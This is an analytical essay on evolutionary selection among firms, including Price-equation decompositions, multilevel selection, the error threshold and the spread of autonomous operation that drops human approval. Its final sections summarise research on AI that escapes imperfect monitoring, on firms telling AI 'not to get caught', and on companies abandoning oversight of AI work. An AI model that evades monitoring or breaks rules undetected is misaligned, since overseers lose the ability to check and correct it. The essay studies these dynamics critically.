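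Economists often discuss such thresholds as cases of increasing returns, in which the benefit of something grows as more people use it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, found that market shares can then lock in, possibly on the worse option, even if every individual choice is rational. Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, trace increasing returns to learning by producers and to benefits users get from each other. Switching costs add to the lock-in, as with petrol cars and the network of fuel stations built for them.

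Lock-in need not be permanent. In Cantner and Vannuccini's replicator model, selection favours whichever alternative is ahead, while efforts to improve each alternative bring diminishing returns. Under some conditions, the market's movement towards a single winner can reverse.

Some kinds of increasing returns produce no threshold. Metcalfe distinguished several kinds in 1994 and related Fisher's principle to the work of the economists Nicholas Kaldor and Petrus Verdoorn, who held that productivity rises faster where output grows faster. This effect widens an existing lead. Suppose each extra point of growth cuts a firm's unit cost by an extra 0.1 points a year. In the ten-firm industry, the autonomous firms' cost advantage would widen from 10 points to about 16.5 in a decade, and their growth gap from 5 points to about 8. But the practice with lower costs at the start would win however rare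 it was. A threshold requires a practice's benefit to depend on how common it is, so that the ranking of the two practices can change.

Decreasing returns, the opposite case, can also fail to produce a stable mix. In *A computational model of economies of scale and market share instability*, Mazzucato simulated firms whose market share affected how fast they cut costs. When larger shares slowed cost reduction, market shares became unstable and could end up in several patterns.

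### Cheap copying and costly information

In 1980 the economist John Conlisk modelled a population of optimisers, who pay to work out the best action, and imitators, who avoid that cost by copying what optimisers did earlier and so are always slightly out of date. Optimisers take over if working out the best action is cheap, but both types survive if it is expensive enough, because imitators do well only while there are optimisers to copy.

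Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), a survey of such models, concludes that people who reason imperfectly may disappear, dominate or coexist with better reasoners, depending on the conditions. One condition is how firms affect each other's prices. Schipper's *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot oligopoly* studies a market in which a few firms each choose how much to produce. Optimisers choose the most profitable response to their rivals' last output, while imitators copy the output of the most successful firm. In the long run, the imitators earn more than the optimisers. While the price is above cost, the firm that produces most earns most, so imitators increase their output and optimisers respond by reducing theirs.

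But the two types need not coexist if firms can also switch rules. In *Evolving Rules* (2025), which studies the same kind of market, all firms end up using one rule under some assumptions about how they switch.

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, gave the best-known argument for coexistence. Traders can pay for information about an asset's future return or rely on its price. When informed traders learn that the return will be high, they buy and push up the price, so others can infer part of what they know. Random changes in the asset's supply also move the price, so others can't infer everything. As more traders become informed, others can infer more from the price, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed traders to profit from.

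Traders switch until both types do equally well. In the model, this happens when

Var(return | price)/Var(return | information) = e^(2αc)

where c is the cost of the information and α measures how strongly traders dislike risk. The left side compares the uncertainty left after seeing only the price with the uncertainty left after buying the information. If the right side is 1.25, uninformed traders face 25% more variance, which is just enough to make paying worthwhile for the others.

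Suppose the information predicts half the variance of the return and 40% of traders buy it. If its cost fell by about 57%, the right side would fall to 1.1 and the share of traders who buy it would rise to about 69%. Cheaper information therefore attracts more traders, but not necessarily all of them.

If prices revealed all information, nobody would have a reason to pay for it. But if nobody paid for it, prices would reveal none, and buying information would become profitable again. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that no competitive equilibrium exists when prices reveal everything.

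Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, models a similar idea with a replicator equation. Disciplined traders profit from the pricing errors of traders who follow emotion or rules of thumb, and the latter benefit from the more accurate prices that disciplined trading produces. The fitness gap has exactly the form a − bx. In Zhang's main example, a is 0.6 and b is 1.6, so disciplined traders settle at 37.5% of the market.

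Algorithms and AI make disciplined trading cheaper, which raises a. In the example, removing disciplined trading's entire extra cost of 0.4 would raise its share to 62.5%. It would replace trading by rule of thumb entirely only if it became at least 0.6 cheaper. But Zhang warns that b could change sign if many traders used similar data and models and reacted together. The stable mix would then become a threshold, and a small change could shift the whole market to one way of trading. The model is theoretical, so it does not show which case describes real markets.

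### Could human supervision survive by becoming rare?

Some customers may pay more for a service in which a person checks each decision. As these services become scarce, the remaining ones can serve the customers who value them most.

Suppose approval adds 10 points to a firm's unit cost, on a scale where the average price is 100. Customers differ in how much extra they would pay for supervised service, with amounts spread evenly from zero to 12.5 points. If autonomous firms hold a share x of the market, supervised firms can sell to the 1 − x of customers who value supervision most, at a premium of 12.5x. The autonomous firms' profit advantage is then 10 − 12.5x. With a pass-through of 0.3, the growth gap is 3 − 3.75x percentage points a year, so autonomous operation settles at 80% of the market, where the gap is zero. The other 20% of customers would pay at least the 10 points that approval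 costs.

The outcome depends on how much customers' willingness to pay extra varies, as well as on its average. If every customer would pay exactly 6.25 points extra, the average would be the same, but no customer would cover the cost of approval. Autonomous firms would keep a profit advantage of 3.75 points at every market share, and supervision would disappear.

The practice could also disappear if it became more expensive as fewer firms used it, perhaps because trained reviewers and specialist auditors became hard to find. If its extra cost rose from 10 points when every firm used it to 12.5 when very few did, even the customer willing to pay the most would barely cover it. *Heterogeneity and Increasing Returns May Drive Socio-Economic Transitions* (2007) simulates a similar conflict between scale and varied tastes in competition between standard and environmentally friendly products.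 For simple distributions of tastes, the effect of increasing returns on final market shares depends only on how strong those returns are relative to the spread in what customers will pay.

If scarcity helps supervised service, the premium customers pay for it should rise as it becomes scarcer. This could be tested if a national chain dropped supervision in all its branches for reasons unrelated to local demand. Supervised rivals near those branches should then be able to raise their prices or grow faster. Comparing towns where supervised service is common with towns where it is rare would be a poor test, because it may be rare where few people want it. Purchases would be stronger evidence than surveys, since people may say they value human checks but choose the cheaper service.

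Customers must also be able to tell the difference. In the ten-firm industry, approval concerns the firm's own purchasing, which its customers never see, so a premium seems unlikely. A premium is more plausible for medical or legal advice, where the client may meet the person responsible. Even there, a firm could advertise supervision while its reviewers approved everything unread. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon which found that giving people an incentive to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. If genuine supervision cost more than 12.5 points in the example, its stable share would be zero.

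### Spreading while profits fall

Frequency dependence also requires a correction to Fisher's principle. When firms' growth rates change as well as their shares, the Price equation adds a within-firm effect to the variance:

dḡ/dt = Var(g) + Σsᵢ(dgᵢ/dt)

If the within-firm effect is negative and outweighs the variance, average growth falls even though the faster-growing firms keep gaining share.

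Suppose savings from autonomy lower the industry's prices, so that every firm's growth rate falls by 1 point for every 10 points of share that autonomous operation gains. The growth gap stays at 5 points throughout.

| Autonomous share | Growth of autonomous firms | Growth of approving firms | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| 20% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| 60% | 3% | −2% | 1% |
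| Near 100% | −1% | −6% | −1% |

When the autonomous share is 20%, selection adds 0.04 points a year to average growth. But that share rises by 0.8 points over the year, which lowers every firm's growth by 0.08 points, so average growth falls by a net 0.04 points. By the end, the winning firms are shrinking, whereas the approving firms they replaced once grew by 4% a year. Customers gain from the lower prices in this example, so the fall in profits does not mean that society as a whole is worse off.

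Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a case in which workers and owners both lose. Each firm in their model decides how many tasks to automate. The firm keeps all the wages it saves, but displaced workers spend less, and all firms share the lost demand equally.

Suppose an industry has ten firms, and automating a task saves a firm 30 but reduces spending on the industry's products by 40. A firm that automates alone bears only 4 of that loss and gains 26 per task. If all ten automate, each saves 30 and loses 40, so each ends up 10 worse off. But a firm that didn't automate while the other nine did would lose 36. Automating is the better choice for each firm whatever the others do.

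In a version of the model where each further task is harder to automate, firms stop before automating everything. In one numerical example with many competitors, they automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profit.

This is an equilibrium model, not a replicator model. Its firms are identical, choose once, at the same time, and all produce the same output, so none gains market share. But the payoffs follow the same pattern as those in the table. A firm that automates earns 30 more per task than one that does not, however far both firms' profits have fallen. If profit led to growth, automation would keep gaining share while profits fell.

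Selection could spread automation that no profit-maximising firm would choose. Suppose there are only two firms and automating a task saves 10 instead of 30. The firm that automates bears half of the lost demand, so it ends up 10 worse off, but it still loses less than its rival, which ends up 20 worse off. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer calls such behaviour spiteful and uses it to show that Friedman's claim about survival can fail when firms have market power.

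The losses in *The AI Layoff Trap* depend heavily on where displaced workers spent their wages. The figure of 40 would follow if each task had paid 100 in wages, workers recovered 20% of those wages through new jobs or benefits, and they spent half their income on the industry's products. That share may be reasonable for mass-market consumer goods taken together. If workers spent only 2% of their income on one industry's products, the lost demand would be 1.6 per task and automation would raise every firm's profit. The loss would also vanish if displaced workers quickly found equally well-paid jobs, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that past displacement led to large, lasting falls in earnings.

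## Selection inside firms and between them

In the automation model above, each firm gains by automating even though all firms together lose. A similar conflict can arise one level down, between a firm and its units. Suppose a sales team keeps its best leads instead of passing them to the team that could serve those customers best. The team may beat its targets and win a bigger budget while the firm loses sales. Hoarding then spreads within the firm, but firms where it is common lose customers to firms whose teams share leads.

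### Splitting the within-firm effect

The within-firm effect in the Price equation combines two processes. A firm's average can change because its units change, or because some of its units grow faster than others. Applying the equation a second time, to the units of firm i, separates them:

wᵢΔzᵢ = Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ) + Eⱼ(wᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ)

Here zᵢⱼ is the characteristic of unit j in firm i, zᵢ is the firm's average, and wᵢⱼ is the unit's growth factor divided by the average growth factor of the whole industry. Putting this into the original equation gives

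Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E[Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)] + E[Eⱼ(wᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ)]

The first term measures selection between firms, the second measures selection among units of the same firm, and the third measures change inside the units. Andersen notes that one can keep splitting the last term until no meaningful selection remains inside the units. He also notes that selection may be deliberate at some levels. Managers, for example, decide which of a firm's teams will grow.

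Suppose two firms each have 100 equal-sized sales teams. Cooperative teams share their leads and selfish ones keep them. Every team does better in firm A, where most teams share, but selfish teams grow faster than cooperative ones in both firms.

| Firm | Type of team | Size at start | Growth factor | Size at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperative | 80 | 1.4 | 112 |
| A | Selfish | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
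| B | Cooperative | 20 | 1.0 | 20 |
| B | Selfish | 80 | 1.1 | 88 |

Cooperation becomes less common in both firms, falling from 80% to 78.9% in A and from 20% to 18.5% in B. Yet its overall share rises from 50% to 52.8%, or 132 out of 250, because firm A grows much faster than firm B. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

To apply the equation, let z be 1 for a cooperative team and 0 for a selfish one. Relative fitness is 1.42/1.25, or 1.136, for firm A and 0.864 for firm B. Selection between firms adds 4.1 percentage points to the share of cooperative teams, and selection within firms subtracts 1.3. No team changes its behaviour, so the third term is zero.

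This success would not last if the four growth factors stayed the same. Cooperation would peak at about 64% in the eighth period, fall to 50% by the twentieth, and then decline towards zero. The selfish teams in firm A grow fastest, so they eventually outnumber all the other teams.

### When selection between firms wins

Cooperating lowers a team's growth factor by 0.1 in either firm. But growth factors are 0.4 higher in firm A, where cooperation is 60 points more common. At that rate, going from no cooperation to full cooperation would add 0.67 to every team's growth factor. Call the cost c and the benefit v. Cooperation gains ground overall if

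(variance between firms)/(total variance) > c/v

The rule comes from adding the two selection effects. Before dividing by the average growth factor, the effect between firms is (v − c) times the variance between firms, and the effect within firms is −c times the variance within them. In the example, 36% of the variance in cooperation (0.09 out of 0.25) lies between firms, well above the 15% that the rule requires.

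If the firms started with 60% and 40% cooperative teams instead, only 4% of the variance would lie between them, and cooperation would fall from 50% to 48.5%. Selection between firms therefore outweighs selection inside them most easily when firms differ from each other and the units inside each firm are alike. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* similarly explains that when similar animals group together, selection has less variation to act on within groups and more between them.

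If teams changed firms at random after every period, both firms would soon have the same proportion of cooperative teams, and only the selection against cooperation inside firms would remain. For cooperation to last, something has to keep renewing the differences between firms. For example, founders could start new firms with only cooperative teams.

The rule also applies to a department that drops human approval, grows faster, and leaves other departments to deal with its mistakes. Competition between firms could stop the practice from spreading only if firms differed enough in how many of their departments had dropped approval.

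### Is the split only bookkeeping?

Biologists have argued since the 1960s about whether selection between groups is a real force or just a result of how the total change is divided up. A between-firm effect can appear even when a team's firm has no effect on its growth. Suppose cooperative teams grow by a factor of 1.3 and selfish ones by 1.2, whichever firm they are in. Firm A still grows faster because a larger share of its teams are cooperative, and 0.7 points of cooperation's 2-point gain count as selection between firms in the Price equation.

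The grouping can also be arbitrary. Andersen points out that the equation works equally well if one groups firms by the first letter of their names, and recommends choosing groups that test a theory.

One remedy is contextual analysis, which regresses each unit's growth on its own characteristic and its group's average. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* uses this method for aggressive mating, because the Price equation can count a by-product of individual selection as group selection. In the original sales example, the regression gives −0.1 for a team's own cooperation and +0.67 for its firm's average. In the example where firms make no difference, it gives +0.1 for the team's own cooperation and zero for the firm's average.

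This method can also mislead. Suppose every firm grows by the same amount and the teams within each firm compete for a fixed budget. A team's growth then depends on how it compares with the other teams in its firm, so the regression shows an effect of the firm's average even though no firm outgrows another. To interpret either result, a researcher needs to know how firms raise money and how managers divide it.

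Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies of this debate. They conclude that the Price equation's terms do not by themselves show the level at which selection acts, but can be informative about causes when they match the process that produced the data. *Price's equation made clear* treats group selection and selection through relatives as two descriptions of one process, and the long dispute as largely needless. Under both positions, the split can be used to measure what happened. But a firm that wants to encourage cooperation needs to know whether changing its mix of teams would make it grow, which requires causal evidence.

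### Danish firms and industries

Holm applied the nested equation one level up, with firms as the units and industries as the groups. The data cover most private employment in Denmark, and productivity is value added per full-time worker. The table compares the results with those of the ordinary equation, which ignores industries. All figures are percentage points of productivity growth over the whole period.

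| Effect | 1992–1999, ordinary | 1992–1999, nested | 2000–2010, ordinary | 2000–2010, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection between industries | – | −0.76 | – | 3.34 |
| Selection between firms | 1.81 | 2.19 | 8.11 | 4.86 |
| Change inside firms | −0.22 | −0.22 | 6.89 | 6.89 |
| Entry | 0.89 | 1.18 | 5.21 | 6.28 |
| Exit | 0.93 | 1.03 | 2.41 | 1.23 |

In the 1990s, workers moved towards industries with low output per worker, such as retailing, which partly hid the selection between firms in the same industry. An estate agency might be far more productive than its rivals but less productive than the average Danish firm, so its growth would count as a loss in the ordinary equation.

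The opposite happened after 2000, when furniture-making declined and pharmaceuticals grew. The ordinary equation combined this shift with competition inside industries, which made selection between firms look two thirds larger than in the nested version.

Selection between firms in the same industry accounted for 64% of productivity growth in the first period and 22% in the second. Both figures are well above the 10% typical among surviving manufacturers in other countries. However, productivity grew by only 3.4% in the first period, so even a modest effect was a large share of the total.

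The length of the interval matters even more. A single comparison of 2000 with 2008 gives 4.8 points for selection between firms and 4.9 for change inside them. Adding up the eight yearly comparisons gives 17.2 for selection and −3.7 for change inside firms. As Holm expected, selection looks weaker over the longer interval. But errors in yearly staff numbers can also inflate the selection effect, so the yearly figures probably overstate it.

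Holm also found that wide differences between firms can make up for a weak link between productivity and growth. From 2007 to 2010, the correlation between the two was only 0.03, yet selection accounted for 83% of productivity growth under the ordinary equation.

Selection between firms was strongest when the economy was stagnating. In yearly comparisons, it contributed 11.6 points in 2000–2003, 4.5 in the expansion that followed, and 3.2 in the contraction of 2007–2010. A downturn alone therefore does not seem to strengthen selection. Holm suggests that a sudden contraction may hit good firms as well as bad ones, but describes these conclusions as speculative.

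### Competition and trust at work

If selection between firms favours cooperation, people in more competitive industries might be more trusting. In *The origins of human prosociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) found in survey data that people were more trusting if their firms faced more competition. Trust also rose among people who lived in states where competition increased or who moved to more competitive industries.

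In one experiment, players contributed money to a shared pool. In the competitive version, a group received its payout only if it contributed at least as much as a rival group. Players contributed more under competition and afterwards reported more trust in other people.

These results fit cultural group selection, in which cooperative norms spread because groups that have them do better. But the results do not show that firms with uncooperative staff shrank. A person who becomes more trusting after changing jobs adds to the change inside units, not to selection. In the experiment, competition also gave players a direct reason to contribute, since a slightly larger contribution could decide whether their group received anything.

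*Between-group competition and human cooperation* shows that incentives alone can have a large effect. Competition sharply raised cooperation even though the experimenters formed new groups every round, so no group lasted long enough to spread its norms. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) came closer to selection by removing the lowest-earning groups from the game. Contributions became very high, but the threat of removal also gave players an incentive to contribute.

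Competition within a group can have a different effect from competition between groups. In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness* (Liu, Lin and Xin, 2014), acquaintances played an investment game. Both kinds of competition increased trust, but people who competed with members of their own group became less trustworthy. A firm that ranks its teams against each other could therefore lose some of the cooperation that competition with other firms encourages. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* also describes mixed findings in the literature, with competition strengthening or weakening cooperation depending on the rules and on what people know about each other.

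### Machines that make more machines

AI could create a similar conflict if it helps to produce more AI. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which each firm runs one machine. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets, but the software determines how the machine divides its output between consumer goods and new machines. Each new machine carries a copy of that software.

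In the efficient version of this economy, each machine makes exactly one replacement and uses the rest of its output for goods. If a copying error produces software that causes each machine to make an average of 1.01 replacements, whether that software spreads depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can identify the software exactly, copies of the faulty machine sell for nothing, so firms have no reason to supply them with enough electricity to multiply. If buyers cannot distinguish the machines, the faulty ones get the same price and the same electricity as the others, and they spread. The only stable outcome is for machines to make only machines and for people to consume nothing.

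Ely and Szentes's main result is that this also happens when buyers can observe a machine's output of new machines with a small error. Let h be the number of copies a machine makes, a the largest possible error, and G(x) the probability that the error is at most x. Even if buyers scrapped every copy from a machine with an impossibly high reading, the faulty software would multiply each generation by at least

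h × G(1 + a − h)

Small deviations are the hardest to stop. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 in either direction and has a triangular distribution, so that large errors are rarer than small ones. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then gives an impossible reading only 0.5% of the time, so its software still multiplies by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and spreads. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gives an impossible reading 12.5% of the time, so strict buyers could eliminate it.

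Under this result, the spread could still be slow. At 1.005 per generation, the faulty software would take about 470 generations to become ten times as common. With errors ten times smaller, the fastest spread that the formula guarantees would take about 46,000.

The proof also requires the probability of an error to fall smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would give an impossible reading 5% of the time, and scrapping its copies would stop it. The claim that any imperfection in monitoring leads to disaster is therefore too strong. The model also assumes that people cannot change the software. A manufacturer that installed a tested version on every new machine would prevent copying errors from building up.

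### People and AI in the same equation

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the nested equation to firms whose members include both people and AI agents. The extended equation has one term for selection between groups, one for selection among people within a group, one for selection among AI agents, and two cross terms. The first cross term is the covariance between people's fitness, such as their promotions, and the performance of the AI agents they work with. The second is the covariance between AI agents' fitness, such as how widely the firm uses them, and the people's performance.

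These cross terms do not follow from the Price equation, which pairs each member's fitness only with that member's own characteristic. If AI agents make up a fraction a of a group, the covariance across all its members is

Cov(w, z) = (1 − a)Covₚ(w, z) + a Covₘ(w, z) + a(1 − a)(w̄ₘ − w̄ₚ)(z̄ₘ − z̄ₚ)

where p stands for people and m for AI agents. The last term is selection between the two types, and it is positive if the better-performing type grows faster. Harré's equation leaves out this term and the weights a and 1 − a. It also has no term for members whose own performance changes.

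In a small example, a group has two people and two AI agents. The better person and the better agent each perform at 10 and grow by a factor of 1.2, while the other two each perform at 6 and grow by a factor of 0.8. Average performance rises from 8 to 8.4, a gain of 0.4. Harré's two within-group terms are 0.4 each, so they already add up to 0.8, twice the actual gain. The cross terms bring the total to 1.6 if the better person works with the better agent, or to zero if the better person works with the worse agent.

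The cross terms can still be useful measurements. Harré defines them over people and AI agents who interact, so a positive value could show that successful people tend to work with better AI. Finding out whether better AI makes people successful would require a separate test, such as assigning AI agents at random.

Harré also models how a firm's rules can change selection inside it. In one example, the penalty for cheating rises with each offence until cheating no longer benefits the cheater. Rules spread from firm to firm according to the performance they produce minus the cost of enforcing them. In the sales example, a rule that lowered the growth factor of selfish teams by 0.1 would remove their advantage, and cooperation would rise to 55% instead of 52.8%.

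### Protecting variety with group boundaries

Some ways of using AI can also help individuals at the expense of their group. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares people who use AI as a complement, taking suggestions but doing most of the work, with people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result.

In their model, each person tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but a few do better, and the next generation copies them. AI reduces the typical shortfall, α, and also the spread of results, β. In a group of N people who all use AI in the same way, the highest skill rises each generation by an average of about

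β(ln N + 0.58) − α

Suppose a group has 333 people, with an α of 5 and a β of 1 when nobody uses AI. In one of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons, using AI as a complement cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while using it as a substitute cuts both by half. The table shows the formula's results in each case.

| Use of AI | Average shortfall from the person copied | Rise in highest skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
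| None | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Complement | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Substitute | 2.2 | 0.7 |

On average, substitute users come closest to matching the person they copy, but their group improves most slowly. Their results vary so little that the few who surpass that person do so by only a small margin. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, populations that adopted complement use overtook those that adopted substitute use after 18 generations.

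People in the model also copy each other's way of using AI, and are more likely to copy someone with higher skill. In a single mixed population, substitute use took over. In another simulation, 1,000 people were split into three groups, where one started without AI, one with 10% complement users, and one with 10% substitute users. People looked within their own group for someone to copy 85% of the time, and complement use spread to all three groups. In a larger set of runs with different settings, complement use took over only when that share was above about 90%.

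Complement use needs some contact between groups to spread, but too much contact lets substitute use in before the slower benefits of complement use have built up. The groups do not grow or close, so a successful group influences the others only through copying. Among firms, rapid imitation could therefore weaken selection for practices whose benefits take years to appear. If firms copied each other's use of AI within months, they would behave much like a single mixed population.

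Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model has little direct empirical support. They also note that it does not account for AI speeding up learning enough to make up for the lost variety, or for developers making AI's output more varied.

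## Whether firms copy themselves well enough for selection to accumulate

The takeover times worked out so far assume that firms keep a practice as they grow. Real firms sometimes lose one. A new purchasing director might bring back the approval rule, or a new branch might never learn how the automated checks work. Let ε (epsilon) be the fraction of autonomous output that reverts to approval each year. The two-practice equation becomes

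dx/dt = x(1 − x)d − εx

and the autonomous share settles at 1 − ε/d. With a growth gap of 5% a year and 2% of output reverting, it settles at 60%. If 5% or more reverts each year, the practice dies out even though its users keep growing faster than their rivals.

Losses matter more for a practice with many parts. Suppose the practice works only when complete, and each part has a 0.1% chance of lapsing in a given year. A growth gap of 5% can then sustain a practice with up to about 50 parts. If the chance is 1%, the limit is about five. Biologists call the equivalent limit for genes the error threshold.

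A single round of selection can therefore spread a simple practice that already exists, such as ordering without approval, even if firms copy it imperfectly. Building a complex new practice by selection alone is much harder, because firms have to preserve the first improvement until a second arises and spreads, then preserve both until a third does, and so on for many rounds.

### Yudkowsky's argument

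The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that competition selects among firms but hardly makes them evolve. In response to a claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, he asked how much pressure there is.

The argument starts from the selection effect in the Price equation, which requires firms to differ both in a characteristic and in how fast they multiply. Its next premise is that companies inherit little from their parents, because much of a company's character comes from its senior managers, and a chief executive cannot be copied when the company spins off a division. If companies hardly resemble their ancestors from four generations back, the effects of any earlier selection are lost. DNA, by contrast, has about one copying error per 100 million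 bases in each generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can take 768 generations to spread and still be intact when another gene that depends on it appears.

In a simple model, each round of selection raises efficiency by 1 point, but the next generation keeps only a fraction h of the total gain so far. The inherited gain can never exceed h/(1 − h) points, which is 1 point if h is 0.5, 9 points if h is 0.9, and 999 points if h is 0.999. When h is 0.5, the last four rounds account for 94% of the gain, much as Yudkowsky describes.

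Yudkowsky also argues that even if firms had always copied themselves perfectly, they would have had at most ten generations to evolve, which is too few. The table compares the post's full list of conditions with the evidence on firms.

| Condition for complex adaptations | How well firms meet it |
|---|---|
| They replicate | Poorly, since most grow without producing new firms |
| Their characteristics vary substantially | Well |
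| Their rates of reproduction vary substantially | Well, if growth counts as reproduction |
| Characteristics and reproduction stay correlated | Weakly, judging by profit and productivity |
| Inheritance is faithful over long periods | Poorly between parent and spin-off |
| New members often make up much of the population | Partly, judging by how many factories open and close in a decade |
| All this continues for many rounds | Poorly |

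Bankruptcy still removes incompetent firms, so the firms we observe are more competent than a random sample would be. Yudkowsky compares this to the night sky, where we are less likely to see stars that burn out quickly, even though the surviving stars do not pass on their long lives to new ones.

This kind of selection supplies little information. If each of ten rounds removed half the firms, the result would be like picking the best of 1,024 designs. A method that depends on 100 yes-or-no choices has more than 10³⁰ possible versions, so blind selection would almost never find the right one. Yudkowsky concludes that people design the complex features of companies and that bankruptcy then filters the results.

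The premise about inheritance is too pessimistic for growing firms, which can extend their practices without having offspring. Gschwandtner's most profitable survivors kept most of their lead for nearly fifty years, so something in them lasted, though their accounts don't show what it was. The conclusion about complex design holds up better, because at the growth gaps estimated earlier, fifty years is too short for even one practice to take over, although it is long enough for a lasting advantage to matter.

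### Firms that cannot clone themselves

The writer Gwern Branwen similarly argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that firms vary and face selection but cannot replicate. A bacterium's clone is hard to tell from the original, whereas a division that leaves a large company may have none of what made its parent successful. If firms could replicate, Gwern argues, all of today's firms would be descended from one hyper-efficient company of fifty years ago.

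Slow selection could also explain the absence of a dominant company. A company with 0.1% of the market that copied itself perfectly and grew 5% a year faster than its rivals would have only about 1.2% of the market after fifty years. To reach 90% over the same period, it would have to grow about 18% a year faster. The absence of such a company is therefore only weak evidence that companies copy themselves poorly.

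Parts of firms can also replicate better than whole firms do. A retail chain opens shops with the same layout, suppliers and software, although its head office may be much harder to copy.

Gwern's stronger point is that a firm's bankruptcy does not reveal which of its millions of decisions were wrong. Managers therefore rely on faster measures, such as forecasts and delivery times. Profit and bankruptcy slowly correct the managers who chose bad measures, so selection mostly checks plans rather than designing them.

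### Copying without reproduction

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that selection can have large effects without building anything complex. Suppose engineers build tiny self-replicating machines with a circuit that stops them multiplying, and one machine loses that circuit through a copying error. Its descendants could multiply without limit after a single step of selection. The loss of an approval rule is similar, because an organisation needs no new complex structure to stop doing something.

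Another reader pointed out that a firm can copy a successful idea without any firm reproducing. A third objected that firms often fail to copy successful ideas, citing statistical quality control, which few American manufacturers adopted despite decades of promotion. The reader who had called copying likely then said only that it was conceivable. Others noted that firms also pass on documents and computer programs, which they can copy exactly, but doubted that a whole business model stays intact when one person passes it on to another.

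Research on culture supports both sides of this exchange. In one simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, improvements accumulated under a wide range of conditions only when learners copied with more than 85% fidelity. The threshold rose to nearly 100% when most individuals began by learning alone. The simulation models the evolution of brains, so these percentages do not apply to firms. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes laboratory experiments in which successive participants improve objects such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. Teaching and language make improvements more likely to accumulate, but selectively copying successful solutions can be enough, even if nobody understands why they work.

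### What exact copying would change

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that AI could remove the obstacle Gwern describes. If a company's workers and managers were all AIs, it could copy its best engineer, a whole team, or the manager who coordinates them. It could also copy its culture and unwritten knowledge, which human firms struggle to pass on. Patel gives only a 25% chance that this is roughly right.

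Copying of this kind would raise the error threshold. If each part of a practice had a one in 100,000 chance of lapsing in a year, a growth gap of 5% could sustain about 5,000 parts instead of 50. But copying every worker does not copy the whole firm. A new branch would still need its own customers, licences and suppliers, and a purchasing team trained on one market's prices might do badly in another. Patel expects private data and intellectual property to become a firm's main protection from rivals.

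Exact copying could also slow selection by reducing variety. Yudkowsky made this point about self-replicating machines. If designers encrypted the machines' instructions so that any change scrambled them, nearly all working copies would be identical. Characteristics would then hardly covary with reproduction.

Firms that rent the same few AI models could become more alike for a similar reason. Suppose lasting differences in growth have a variance of 25 squared percentage points, and differences in staff skill account for four fifths of it. If every firm replaced its staff with the same model and nothing else changed, the variance would fall to 5. By Fisher's principle, selection would raise average growth by 0.05 percentage points a year instead of 0.25. An update to the model would improve every firm at once, which the Price equation counts as a within-firm effect. Selection would act mainly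 between AI suppliers, and on the data and instructions each firm added.

This is possible but has not been measured. Firms might use the same model so differently that the gaps between them widened. They could also create variety on purpose. A company could run 1,000 copies of a purchasing team, each with a different change to its instructions, and keep the version with the lowest costs. If it could measure costs accurately, one such test would provide about as much information as ten rounds of bankruptcy that each removed half the firms.

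The difficulty is choosing the right measure. A version might cut this month's costs by driving away a supplier the firm needs next year. Patel, following Gwern, expects profit and loss in the market to remain the final test. Exact copying therefore has a clearer effect on selection inside firms, where tests can be quick, than on selection between them.

### Selfish or domesticated AI

Faithful copying would also preserve harmful traits. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will tend to spread selfish AI. An AI is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that help its own information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to.

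Hendrycks relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet the second condition without reproducing, because developers reuse code, data and designs. The Price equation requires only that successive versions resemble each other. AI generations could also be very short, so AI systems might go through many rounds of selection in the time a firm takes to open a branch.

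In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI never to break the law, while others tell it not to get caught. The second group has more options and so tends to do better. Because checking costs money, companies also stop checking their AI's work after months without a mistake, and rivals that keep checking fall behind.

Lewontin's conditions establish that selection can happen, but not how strong it is or what it favours. Suppose breaking a rule saves a firm 2% of its sales a year, and regulators catch one offender in ten each year. Breaking the rule is then profitable on average only if the fine is below 20% of annual sales. The same copying and competition could therefore spread AI that breaks the rule or AI that follows it, depending on the size of the fine.

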